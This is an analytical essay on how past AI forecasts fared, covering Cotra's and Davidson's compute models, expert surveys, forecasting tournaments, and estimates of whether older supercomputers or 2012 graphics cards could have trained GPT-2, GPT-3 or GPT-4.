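Crox's update moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. Alexander describes this as the result of putting Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model. In fact the growth figures account for only part of the change. Crox also made a new guess about how much work AI could already do, and he ran the model with each change separately:

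| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Observed growth rates | late 2034 |
| New guess about current automation | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Changing only the growth rates brings the date forward by five or six years, and changing only the guess brings it forward by eight. Changing both brings it forward by less than the sum of the two, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed.

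Crox guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated that they had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Davidson's work implied that going from 1% of tasks to all of them would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's 10^36. Crox in effect replaced the biological anchors with an estimate based on what existing models could do.

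The evidence for 2.5% was thin. METR had found that some models matched researchers who spent about four hours on a set of machine-learning engineering problems, but such tests don't measure what share of a researcher's job a model can take over. Crox admitted that the figure was hard to support with evidence and considered anything from 1% to 10% possible. If growth continues at 12 times a year, a fivefold error in the requirement moves the date by only eight months. The six orders of magnitude are also a judgement, and an error in that number would matter more.

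The published date of 2030 is the average of three further scenarios. Crox assumed growth would slow in the central and conservative scenarios, because training runs would otherwise become too expensive. The central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, and the conservative one in the mid-2030s. In the aggressive scenario, growth doesn't slow and AI can do every task by the end of 2026. That is not going to happen, but the other two forecasts could still prove correct.

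### A method that can't work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's whole approach in 2021. He did not believe that anyone could estimate how much compute an AI would need from facts about brains or evolution. He also expected advanced AI to depend on new ideas that could not be treated as a multiplier on compute. Alexander illustrates the point with aeroplanes, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. Nobody would have predicted that change by measuring how fast some existing machine was improving.

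Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's date was too late. If the methods of 2020 would take until the 2050s to succeed, researchers would probably find better ones during those thirty years.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the forecasting model as a way to set bounds on the date instead of pinpointing it. He argued that if people could afford to train one enormous AI model by brute force with known methods by some year, transformative AI would probably exist by then, and a cleverer method could only bring it sooner. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary of the forecasting model on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the best available method for making a best guess, but conceded that it had little history compared with climate modelling.

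Karnofsky's reply is a good answer to the claim that the exercise was worthless, and Yudkowsky's own argument about better methods supports reading 2050 as a late limit. But the reply defends only part of what Cotra published, because she also gave probabilities for early dates. A late limit is little help to someone deciding whether to prepare for 2030 or 2045. It also holds only if the requirement is high enough, and Yudkowsky thought nobody could know that.

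Events so far favour Cotra on how progress would happen and Yudkowsky on how soon. Alexander points out that AI has improved mainly through more compute and measurable gains in efficiency, with no break as large as the one Yudkowsky seemed to predict. The main candidate for such a break is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. One commenter on Alexander's review argued that this was the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, saying that each earlier GPT had used about a hundred times the training compute of its predecessor, but GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Another commenter answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it adds a one-time gain without changing the long-run trend.

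This argument is not yet settled. Reasoning models are still large language models trained on enormous amounts of text, so they fit Cotra's model fairly well. But her model did not include the compute used to answer questions, which became an important source of progress within four years.

### One or two numbers decide the date

The blogger Nostalgebraist thought that Cotra's long report was based on very little. If computing keeps getting cheaper, any amount of it will eventually be affordable, even enough to rerun evolution, so the forecast date would mostly reflect the assumption that Moore's law continues. Nostalgebraist added that the forecast for algorithms came from one paper about image recognition. Cotra herself had written that of the model's four main parts, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress", as Astral Codex Ten quotes her.

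She had started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months and deliberately lengthened it, because she thought researchers could aim directly at a test such as image recognition but couldn't measure progress towards a transformative model before one existed. Her concern was sensible, but the adjustment moved her estimate in the wrong direction, since methods for language were improving faster than methods for images.

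Alexander replies that the end of Moore's law has not mattered so far, but that Nostalgebraist was right about the model's dependence on a few numbers. He thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. This is easy to test roughly. Start with Cotra's 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, keep the requirement at 10^35 and ignore her limits on algorithms:

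| | Algorithms as Cotra assumed (1.3× a year) | Algorithms as observed (3× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute after 2025 as Cotra assumed (1.7× a year) | 2047 | 2033 |
| Compute after 2025 at the observed rate (3.6× a year) | 2037 | 2031 |

Alexander is right that the algorithms alone account for most of the difference. But correcting only the slowdown in compute also makes the date ten years earlier, so he is too generous in saying she was close on everything else. The 2033 date is the least realistic of the four, because slower growth in compute would probably have slowed gains from algorithms too.

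The same model gives a much later date with other forecasters' inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, about some of Cotra's inputs. They expected spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years. Hadshar found that these answers give a median of about 2090 if Cotra's requirement is unchanged. Spending was the biggest cause of the difference, and the superforecasters' estimate of it soon proved far too low. They expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, which GPT-4 had already exceeded.

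Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a related criticism. Cotra used a wide range of values for the compute requirement but fixed rates of improvement for prices and algorithms. He argued that treating those trends as known made the model's results overconfident. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters in 2026 consider the most likely.

The growth rates above show how much uncertainty was missing. A forecaster in 2020 who was unsure whether effective compute would grow 2.3, 3.6 or 10.7 times a year should have considered dates from 2032 to 2053, even if they had known the requirement exactly. Cotra did publish optimistic and pessimistic versions and let readers change any input. Davidson's model went further, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a Monte Carlo analysis that ran it with 10,000 random combinations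 of inputs. This is the right remedy for Hobbhahn's complaint, as long as the ranges include what actually happens.

Nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn were right that Cotra had been too sure about numbers she had barely studied. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than she assumed, and either error alone could have moved her date by a decade or more.

### Whether the requirement itself was wrong

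The critic who defended Yudkowsky on reasoning models also objected, in the same reply to Alexander, that Alexander had been too lenient about Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement. The critic thought that projecting trends was easy and that Cotra had got the hard part, estimating the requirement, badly wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised Cotra's framework, kept the trends but replaced the anchors with his own estimate.

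The reply argued that a method that produced one meaningless estimate, the evolution anchor, may have produced others. Nematodes account for more than 90% of the computation in that anchor, although what individual worms computed has no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved. Averaging several estimates cancels random errors, but it doesn't correct unsound reasoning behind them.

In defence, Alexander argues that the extreme anchors hardly matter because the highest and lowest cancel out. A forecaster who kept only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would get nearly the same date. The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 is about a third of the overall figure, a difference that moves the date by only 17 months at Cotra's growth rate and six months at the observed rate.

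But this shows only that the average is close to its middle value, which could itself be wrong. The short- and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, which changes the forecast by about 14 years at Cotra's growth rate and five at the observed one. Crox's requirement, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's, brought his forecast forward by eight years. Faster growth reduces the effect of mistakes about the requirement but doesn't eliminate it.

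Cotra's horizon is how long it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. Alexander confuses this with how long a task takes a person when he concludes that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI can handle short tasks and has not transformed the world. He cites METR's finding that AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and had nearly reached tasks that take a day. Language models that learned mostly by predicting the next token, with feedback at every word, went on to do work lasting hours. This is some indirect evidence that long tasks may not require long horizons in training, which would make Cotra's higher estimates too high. The evidence is not conclusive, because developers have also trained recent models on long tasks directly.

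The requirement will remain untested until someone trains a transformative model, or until effective compute passes 10^35 FLOP without anyone having trained one. If growth continues at the rate Alexander reports, the largest training run will reach that level in about 2032.

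## Surveys and tournaments on language tasks

Cotra's compute requirement may stay untested for years, but many forecasts about particular language tasks can already be checked. Since 2016, AI researchers have estimated in surveys when machines will write a good essay or a bestselling novel, and tournament forecasters have predicted models' scores on written exams. Errors in these forecasts are easier to measure because each one concerns a stated task or test.

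### What AI researchers expected in 2016

The largest surveys come from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the earliest in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. Each respondent judged only a few of the 32 tasks, so between 24 and 52 people gave a date for each task.

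Respondents gave three estimates for each task, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would be feasible. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the combined forecast. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to, even if no such system existed yet.

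| Task | 2016 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert who can search the web | 2023 | Disputed |
| Translate most kinds of text as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | By March 2023 |
| Write a history essay that earns a high grade at high school | 2026 | November 2022 to March 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert who can search the web | 2026 | Disputed |
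| Give good answers to questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | By March 2023 |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document, as well as a team of experts | 2033 | Disputed, partial success in 2024 |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | Disputed |

The essay forecast is the easiest to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in American history, which includes essays, and GPT-3.5 the second-highest. The respondents' forecasts were about three years too late for essays and about one year too late for translation. Because the survey asked when the tasks would be feasible, the true errors may be up to a year larger. Even so, they are much smaller than those of the Delphi panels, which predicted machine translation decades too early.

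The dates for the disputed items depend on how a reader interprets the survey's wording. By 2023, models gave good answers to most factual questions but sometimes invented facts, and the survey compared them with an expert who could look things up. A reader who cares mainly about the typical answer would date the two question-answering tasks to about 2023, but a focus on the worst answers would lead to a later year.

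On the task of translating a newly discovered language, Google reported in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro had learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. But the materials included a grammar book, and matching one learner is easier than matching a team of experts.

The bestseller item is the hardest to judge, because making the list depends on publicity and the author's name as well as the writing. The economists Reimers and Waldfogel found that since language models came into use, quality had risen among the top 1,000 books released each month in a category, but not among the top 100. Authors who entered the market then mostly produced low-quality work. This suggests that the models had not yet improved bestseller-level books, although it doesn't show what a well-funded laboratory could do.

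The respondents' forecast for competition mathematics was much less accurate. They expected machines to take until 2050 to match the best entrants in the Putnam contest, an exam for American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, compared with 90 for the best student.

### How the dates moved

Grace's group repeated the survey twice. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 replies from about 4,271 researchers (a 17% response rate), collected between June and August 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from October 2023 (a 15% response rate), from a pool widened from two publication venues to six. GPT-3 appeared between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between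 those of 2022 and 2023.

The team tracked two broad milestones, each of which requires machines to work better and more cheaply than people:

| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Researchers could read about GPT-3 in 2020, but it seems to have had almost no effect on these dates. Most of them did not change their expectations until ChatGPT had become famous. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for machines doing every task moved by one year, and the date for every occupation became 26 years later. In the fourteen months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the two dates moved earlier by 13 and 48 years, respectively.

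The dates for language tasks moved too, though by less. Grace and her colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers after trimming the extreme ones:

| Task | Years earlier in 2023 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Translation | 2.7 | −2.3 to 7.6 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2.3 | 0.2 to 4.3 |
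| Simple factual questions | 1.6 | −1.1 to 4.3 |
| High-school essay | 1.2 | −0.2 to 2.7 |

All six dates moved earlier, but chance could account for three of the shifts. The team kept tasks in the survey even if a machine had already done them, so a shift may also be small because the previous forecast was already short. AI Impacts reports that the expected wait for a machine-written bestseller fell by more than half, which put the date at about 2030. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 had earlier dates in the second and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year.

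Some of these medians come from only a few, widely differing answers. In a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), nine researchers estimated when machines would translate as well as people. Their median was ten years, or 2029, but one said one year and another said 200. The survey's wider group expected a machine to write a bestseller by 2034. The 2019 questions differed from Grace's, so the two sets of dates don't form a single series.

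The wording of a survey question can change a forecast by more than a major advance in AI does. In each of Grace's surveys, half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats describe the same curve, but in 2023 the respondents who named years expected a machine that can do every task in 17 years, while those who gave probabilities expected it in 34. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the surveys. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the team averaged the results.

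The 69-year gap between the 2023 forecasts for tasks and occupations is even stranger. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the difference. They noted that respondents had considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, before estimating when all occupations would be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind.

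Wording matters less for a task that respondents think is nearly solved or far away. Grace (2017) listed four tasks that respondents did not expect machines to do within ten years under either format: writing a bestseller, translating a newly discovered language, matching the best entrants in the Putnam contest and proving publishable theorems. Respondents rated beating people at the video game Angry Birds the easiest task, and even there the date for 90% confidence was six years away in one format and ten in the other.

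In 2023, researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, which weakens the sample on language because companies had built all the leading language models. Forecasts also varied by region. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected a machine that could do every task to arrive in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. By 2023, respondents from Asia gave forecasts only 11 years earlier than everyone else's.

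The 2023 survey is the most recent in the series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted, still relied on it as the latest large survey.

### Steinhardt's tournament

Experienced forecasters might do better than AI researchers, who rarely practise forecasting. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a contest to test this. The forecasting company Hypermind asked its forecasters to predict the best score any model would reach on each of four tests by the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025.

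Two of the tests used written questions. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. MATH has problems from high-school competitions, and the model must produce the exact answer. When the contest opened, the best scores were about 44% on MMLU and 6.9% on MATH. The other tests involved recognising actions in videos and classifying images altered to mislead the software.

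| Test | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both written results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. The other two results were within their intervals.

On MMLU, the forecasters did not anticipate a better way to train models. DeepMind's Gopher had already passed their median in December 2021 with 60%. Chinchilla then scored 67.5% in March 2022, also above their median of 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla used almost the same training compute as Gopher but was a smaller model trained on more text, so even a perfect forecast of compute would have missed the gain. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023.

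The surprising result on MATH came from Minerva, a Google model. Google took a language model with 540 billion parameters and trained it further on web pages and papers full of mathematics. The model wrote out its working before answering, attempted each problem many times, and submitted the most common answer. Choosing the most common answer raised its score by almost 17 percentage points, from 33.6% with a single attempt.

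Google published Minerva's results in the last two days of the forecast period. Until then the best published score was still about 7%, so if Google had waited a week, the forecasters' median would have been slightly too high. The best score can stay the same for a year and then jump in a day, so a single deadline is a noisy test of forecasters. The longer forecast was more clearly wrong, because the forecasters had expected a score of about 50% in June 2025 and Minerva reached it three years early.

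In 2021, Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was surprisingly bold. He later judged that the forecasters had done better than he would have, and probably better than most machine-learning researchers.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other fields. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, debated their reasoning and revised their forecasts. This tournament produced the low spending forecasts that pushed the date in Cotra's model to about 2090.

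Most of the questions were about catastrophes later this century, but some had short deadlines. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts for those. It reported how much probability each group had given to the scores that models reached on MATH, on MMLU, and on QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension with passages of several thousand words. It did the same for a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved in July 2025.

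| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress on all four questions, but the experts assigned two to four times as much probability to the actual outcomes as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Across the whole tournament, however, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups.

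These errors are harder to excuse than those in Steinhardt's contest. Chinchilla had appeared before the tournament began and Minerva appeared during its first weeks, so participants could see how inaccurate the previous year's forecasts had been. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slowly. This works well in politics, where dramatic changes are rare, but it is a handicap when the rate of change is rising.

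### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

A survey records opinion on one occasion, but forecasters on Metaculus can change their answers at any time. In January 2020 the site opened a question about when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI. One system had to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest
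- score at least 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to
- beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The system also had to be unified enough to discuss what it was doing, for example by explaining its answer to an exam problem.

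GPT-3 appeared four months after the question opened, but at the start of 2022 the median forecast was still about 2042. It fell to about 2033 in April 2022, after Google announced the language model PaLM and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2. In May, after DeepMind released Gato, it fell further, to about 2028. By the spring of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was about 2026.

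Most of the change in forecasts came before ChatGPT. Metaculus forecasters apparently reacted to research announcements months earlier than the conference authors Grace surveyed, but they too were slow to react to GPT-3. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates on Metaculus questions about weak and strong general AI fell over the years from 50 years away to five.

The median is a poor guide to when people expected machines to master language, because the Atari game requirement alone could delay the forecast date. In March 2023, GPT-4 was close to meeting two of the four criteria, scoring at about the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics and 88% on a pronoun test. But better text prediction doesn't ensure that a system can explore an Atari game in 100 hours. A forecaster who expected fluent machines in 2023 could reasonably have given a much later date for this question.

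### Whether the errors lean one way

Since 2016, forecasters have nearly always expected progress in language and mathematics to come later than it did, but they have expected some physical and visual tasks to be done sooner than they were. Respondents in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by early 2022, which did not happen. They also expected programs to beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds by 2019, when people were still winning. The dates in that survey implied that nine of the 32 tasks would be done by early 2023, and about ten were, because the errors on language tasks and on physical or visual tasks roughly cancelled.

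The way tests are selected can explain part of the lean. Test designers want tests that researchers care about and current models fail, and laboratories then work on those tests. Sarma and colleagues report that models often come close to the top score on a leading test within two years of its release. Tests on which nobody makes progress attract fewer papers and forecasting questions, so a review of forecasts about famous tests mostly covers tests on which models improved quickly.

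Because a record score can't fall, even unbiased forecasters would make their largest errors by guessing too low. When the MATH record was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87 points too low. On MMLU, the limits were 13 and 43 points.

These effects don't fully explain why the forecasts were too low. Steinhardt chose his tests before anyone knew the results, and the results on both written tests were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. A forecaster who knew that scores could only rise should have raised the upper ends of those intervals. The participants in the 2022 tournament could have done the same, and they also had Minerva as a warning.

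However, these failures are not independent. One family of models learned to write essays, answer exam questions, translate and solve mathematics problems within a few years, largely for the same reasons. Anyone who underestimated the gains from larger models and better training would have guessed too low on all of these tests. A dozen missed forecasts about language are therefore closer to one large mistake than to a dozen separate pieces of evidence that forecasters habitually underestimate progress.

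Forecasts that extrapolate recent scores are a useful comparison because they depend less on how cautious the forecaster is. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on 38 language models, fitting each method to older models and using it to predict the scores of newer ones. The best method estimated a model's general ability from its release date, then its test scores from that ability. For the leading models, it was typically off by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 12 for predictions made directly from date or compute. They then forecast that in January 2026 models would score 54% in a simple set-up and 87% in the best one on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. They warned that these figures might be too low. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which is closer to the higher forecast.

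Better methods still depend on the quality of the scores. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited these scores up to 12 August 2026, using public data on 62 AI systems and 12 tests. Only seven systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR estimate of the length of task they could complete half the time. Developers had not disclosed enough to estimate compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and METR had tested none of the 35 open ones. METR was also the source of 52 of the 71 main measurements, so a flaw in its method would affect most of them.

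Progress is also hard to track when a new test replaces one that models have mastered. MMLU-Pro, the successor to MMLU, has harder questions and more answer options. Costa compared six models tested on both. In plain percentages, a gain of one point on the old test went with a gain of 1.3 points on the new one, so joining the two series would make progress appear to speed up at the change. On a scale based on the odds of a correct answer, the speed-up disappeared. Six models are too few to show which scale is right, and Costa calculated that detecting even a 10% difference would take about 23 models.

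This weakness limits conclusions about the pace of progress across several generations of tests, but it barely affects the forecasts above, which named one test and one date. Costa did not examine whether forecasters tend to err in one direction, and the 62 systems were hand-picked. The audit recommends running the same group of open models on each old test and its replacement, which would put the scores on a common scale. An organiser would also have to draw tests at random, including those nobody is trying to beat, to find out how much of any tendency to err in one direction comes from the choice of tests.

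## Could language models have been trained earlier

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, but by the end of 2005 the American government already owned a computer that could, in theory, have trained it in less than six months. GPT-3 followed in 2020, and by late 2012 the government owned a computer that could, in theory, have trained it in about a year and a half. Forecasters who projected computing power mostly assumed that a capability would arrive soon after someone could afford the computation, an assumption that fits this history poorly.

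Such claims are counterfactual timelines, estimates of when a capability would have arrived if some fact had been different. The arithmetic is simple:

training time = training compute / (machine's speed × utilisation)

The cost is the machine's price multiplied by the share of its working life that the run takes up, plus electricity.

Utilisation is a guess for any computer that never did this kind of work. MIT FutureTech used 25% for a 2012 supercomputer because two AI models, Claude Opus and GPT 5.5, judged that figure historically reasonable. That is weak evidence, but a figure well below the 40% typical of modern training seems sensible for machines built for other work.

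### BlueGene/L and Titan

Dynomight estimated that BlueGene/L would have taken 41 days to train GPT-2, dividing the model's 10^21 FLOP by the machine's 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That speed is the machine's score on Linpack, a standard test that involves solving a large set of equations. TOP500's supercomputer ranking, *November 2005* (2005), lists a theoretical peak of 3.67 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which would give 32 days. At 25% of the Linpack speed, the run would have taken 165 days. Estimates of GPT-2's compute vary, so at that speed the run could have taken anywhere from one month to nearly fourteen.

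The price usually given for BlueGene/L, $290 million, is too high. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002) shows that this sum also paid for a second supercomputer, Purple. If $290 million is an upper limit and the machine had a working life of five years, 165 days of use would have cost at most $26 million. Estimates of the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 range from $43,000 to about $100,000.

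Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had a peak speed of 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. For GPT-3 at 25% utilisation:

3.1 × 10^23 / (0.25 × 2.7 × 10^16) = 4.6 × 10^7 seconds, or 531 days

Based on MIT FutureTech's figures for Titan's price and power, this would have cost about $26 million at the time, compared with roughly $4.6 million for the real GPT-3.

A run that long would have been a poor plan. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* argues that about a year is the practical limit while hardware and methods keep improving, because a developer who waits can start later and finish sooner. China's Tianhe-2, about twice as fast as Titan, became the world's fastest computer in June 2013. A team that started training GPT-3 on it then would have finished several weeks before a team that started on Titan in October 2012.

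The Titan estimate may be too pessimistic, though. Supercomputer ratings count arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, and neural networks can use shorter ones. Titan's graphics chips were about three times as fast at 32 bits, so the run might have taken a little over six months if programmers had used the same share of their capacity. But GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken Titan 94 years at the 64-bit speed and more than 30 at the 32-bit speed.

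### From ENIAC to the present

MIT FutureTech applied the same method to a training run of 10^26 FLOP, about the size of a leading model's in 2026. The earliest machine it considered was ENIAC, which was built for the United States Army in 1946 and did about 500 operations a second.

| | ENIAC, 1946 | Titan, 2012 | Rented H100, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and electricity | $724,000 over 9 years | $127 million over 7 years | $1.50 an hour |
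| Useful FLOP in that time | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| FLOP per dollar at the time | 2.0 × 10^5 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 9.5 × 10^17 |
| Cost of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 dollars | $9 billion trillion | $12 billion | $105 million |

The ENIAC figure is about 70 million times the world's present annual economic output, so nobody could have afforded to train a language model in 1946.

An MIT FutureTech essay describes the fall in cost from ENIAC to Titan as 719 trillion-fold, but its own figures give 719 billion-fold. The error affects the rest of its comparison. The essay says hardware efficiency improved 6 trillion times as much from 1946 to 2012 as it has since, but the correct figure is about 6 billion. The correction also reduces the ratio of hardware efficiency growth to investment growth before 2012 from almost 2,000 to 1.7.

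On its own, that correction would seem to undermine the essay's argument that hardware contributed most before 2012, but the essay's broad account of the history survives because the investment figures are also wrong. MIT FutureTech assumes that investment grew 1.5-fold a year until 2012 and 4.3-fold a year afterwards. These are almost exactly the rates at which Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute grew, and training compute already includes the effect of better hardware. If the rates do describe compute, it grew about 420 billion-fold from 1946 to 2012, and cheaper hardware accounts for all of that growth. Since 2012 it has grown about 740 million-fold, of which hardware accounts for a factor of 114 and higher spending for the rest.

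The $12 billion figure for Titan is less useful as a guide to what anyone could have done in 2012, because it covers only the part of the machines' working lives that the training run would use. A single Titan would have needed 470 years. Finishing in 90 days would have taken about 1,900 of them, which would have cost $185 billion to buy.

### Sixteen million graphics cards

Gaming hardware was much cheaper than a supercomputer. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) estimated the largest training run possible in three months on the GTX 580, the $300 graphics card used to train AlexNet in 2012. They set no limit on the budget but required the cards to stay above 80% of their best achievable utilisation. The largest run was 10^26 FLOP, using 16 million cards that would have cost about $5 billion.

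The simulator's main concern is communication. Chips that share a training run must keep exchanging results, and the more chips there are, the less arithmetic each one does between messages. Eventually they spend most of their time waiting. The simulator accounts for how much data the links carry per second, how long a message takes to arrive, and how much fits in each card's 3 gigabytes of memory. It then looks for the best way to divide the work. For this run it chose:

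- 1,024 copies of the model, each reading different text
- 32 stages in each copy, with every stage holding some of the model's layers
- 512 cards in each stage, sharing the arithmetic of every layer

Multiplying these figures gives 16.8 million cards. Splitting a layer's arithmetic between chips requires the most frequent messages, so developers now usually keep it within one machine of eight chips. In 2012, the 512 cards sharing a layer would have been spread over 64 machines, joined by links with a hundredth of the bandwidth of an H100's.

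The result holds only under ideal conditions, and Erdil and Besiroglu had to guess some of the inputs, including the delay on each message. The $5 billion covers only the cards. At about 244 watts each, the cards would have drawn roughly 4 gigawatts, as much as 500 Titan supercomputers. Some would have failed every hour, and somebody would have had to replace them without stopping the run.

The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* put the cost at about ten times that of modern hardware, which matches Erdil and Besiroglu's comparison with the $400 million they estimate for GPT-4's chips. But the simulated run used about five times as much compute as GPT-4, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. Training GPT-4 itself would have needed around 3 million cards and $1 billion, only 2.5 times the estimated price of the chips actually used. That ratio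 makes the 2012 hardware look better than it was, since gaming cards were cheap partly because they lacked the memory and fast links that make training practical. Still, the chips available in 2012 were physically capable of training GPT-4.

### Memory and text

BlueGene/L had enough memory to train GPT-2, but it was split among 65,536 nodes with half a gigabyte each. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter itself and the running records used to update it. GPT-2 would therefore have needed about 24 gigabytes, plus memory for intermediate results, so one copy of the model would have occupied at least about 50 nodes. GPT-3 would have needed 2.8 terabytes before intermediate results. Titan had more than 700 terabytes of memory, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL Debuts Titan Supercomputer* (2012).

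One of Dynomight's readers doubted that anyone could have collected GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text in 2005. OpenAI had chosen that text by following links that Reddit users had upvoted, and Reddit opened only in 2005. Plenty of unfiltered text existed, though. In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, Franz and Brants (2006) announced that Google had gathered just over a trillion words from public web pages, about a hundred times what GPT-2 needed and more than GPT-3 used. But Google released only tables of word counts from this collection, so a laboratory with a supercomputer would have had to gather its own text.

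Google was already using the text to predict words with n-gram models, which counted how often each short sequence of words occurred and estimated the next word from the counts. Franz and Brants reported that the team had repeatedly enlarged its collection tenfold because more text kept helping. A year later, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens.

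More than a decade before GPT-2, Google therefore had the text, many computers, a commercial use for better predictions and evidence that scale helped. But it lacked a method for turning more computation into better predictions. Counting takes very little arithmetic per word, and once the counting is finished, more computation doesn't improve the predictions.

### The missing methods

Dynomight lists some of what researchers lacked in 2005: the transformer, the Adam method for adjusting parameters, techniques for keeping training stable, and modern ways of splitting text into tokens. How much their absence matters depends on how well an older design would have done with the same computer.

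The obvious substitute for the transformer was the LSTM, which dates from 1997. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress in algorithms. At that ratio, BlueGene/L would have needed three years to match GPT-2 with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues estimated factors of 77 and 352 for larger training runs, which would raise the time to between 35 and 160 years. Even these times are too short, because an LSTM processes a passage one token after another, which makes the work hard to spread over BlueGene/L's 65,536 nodes.

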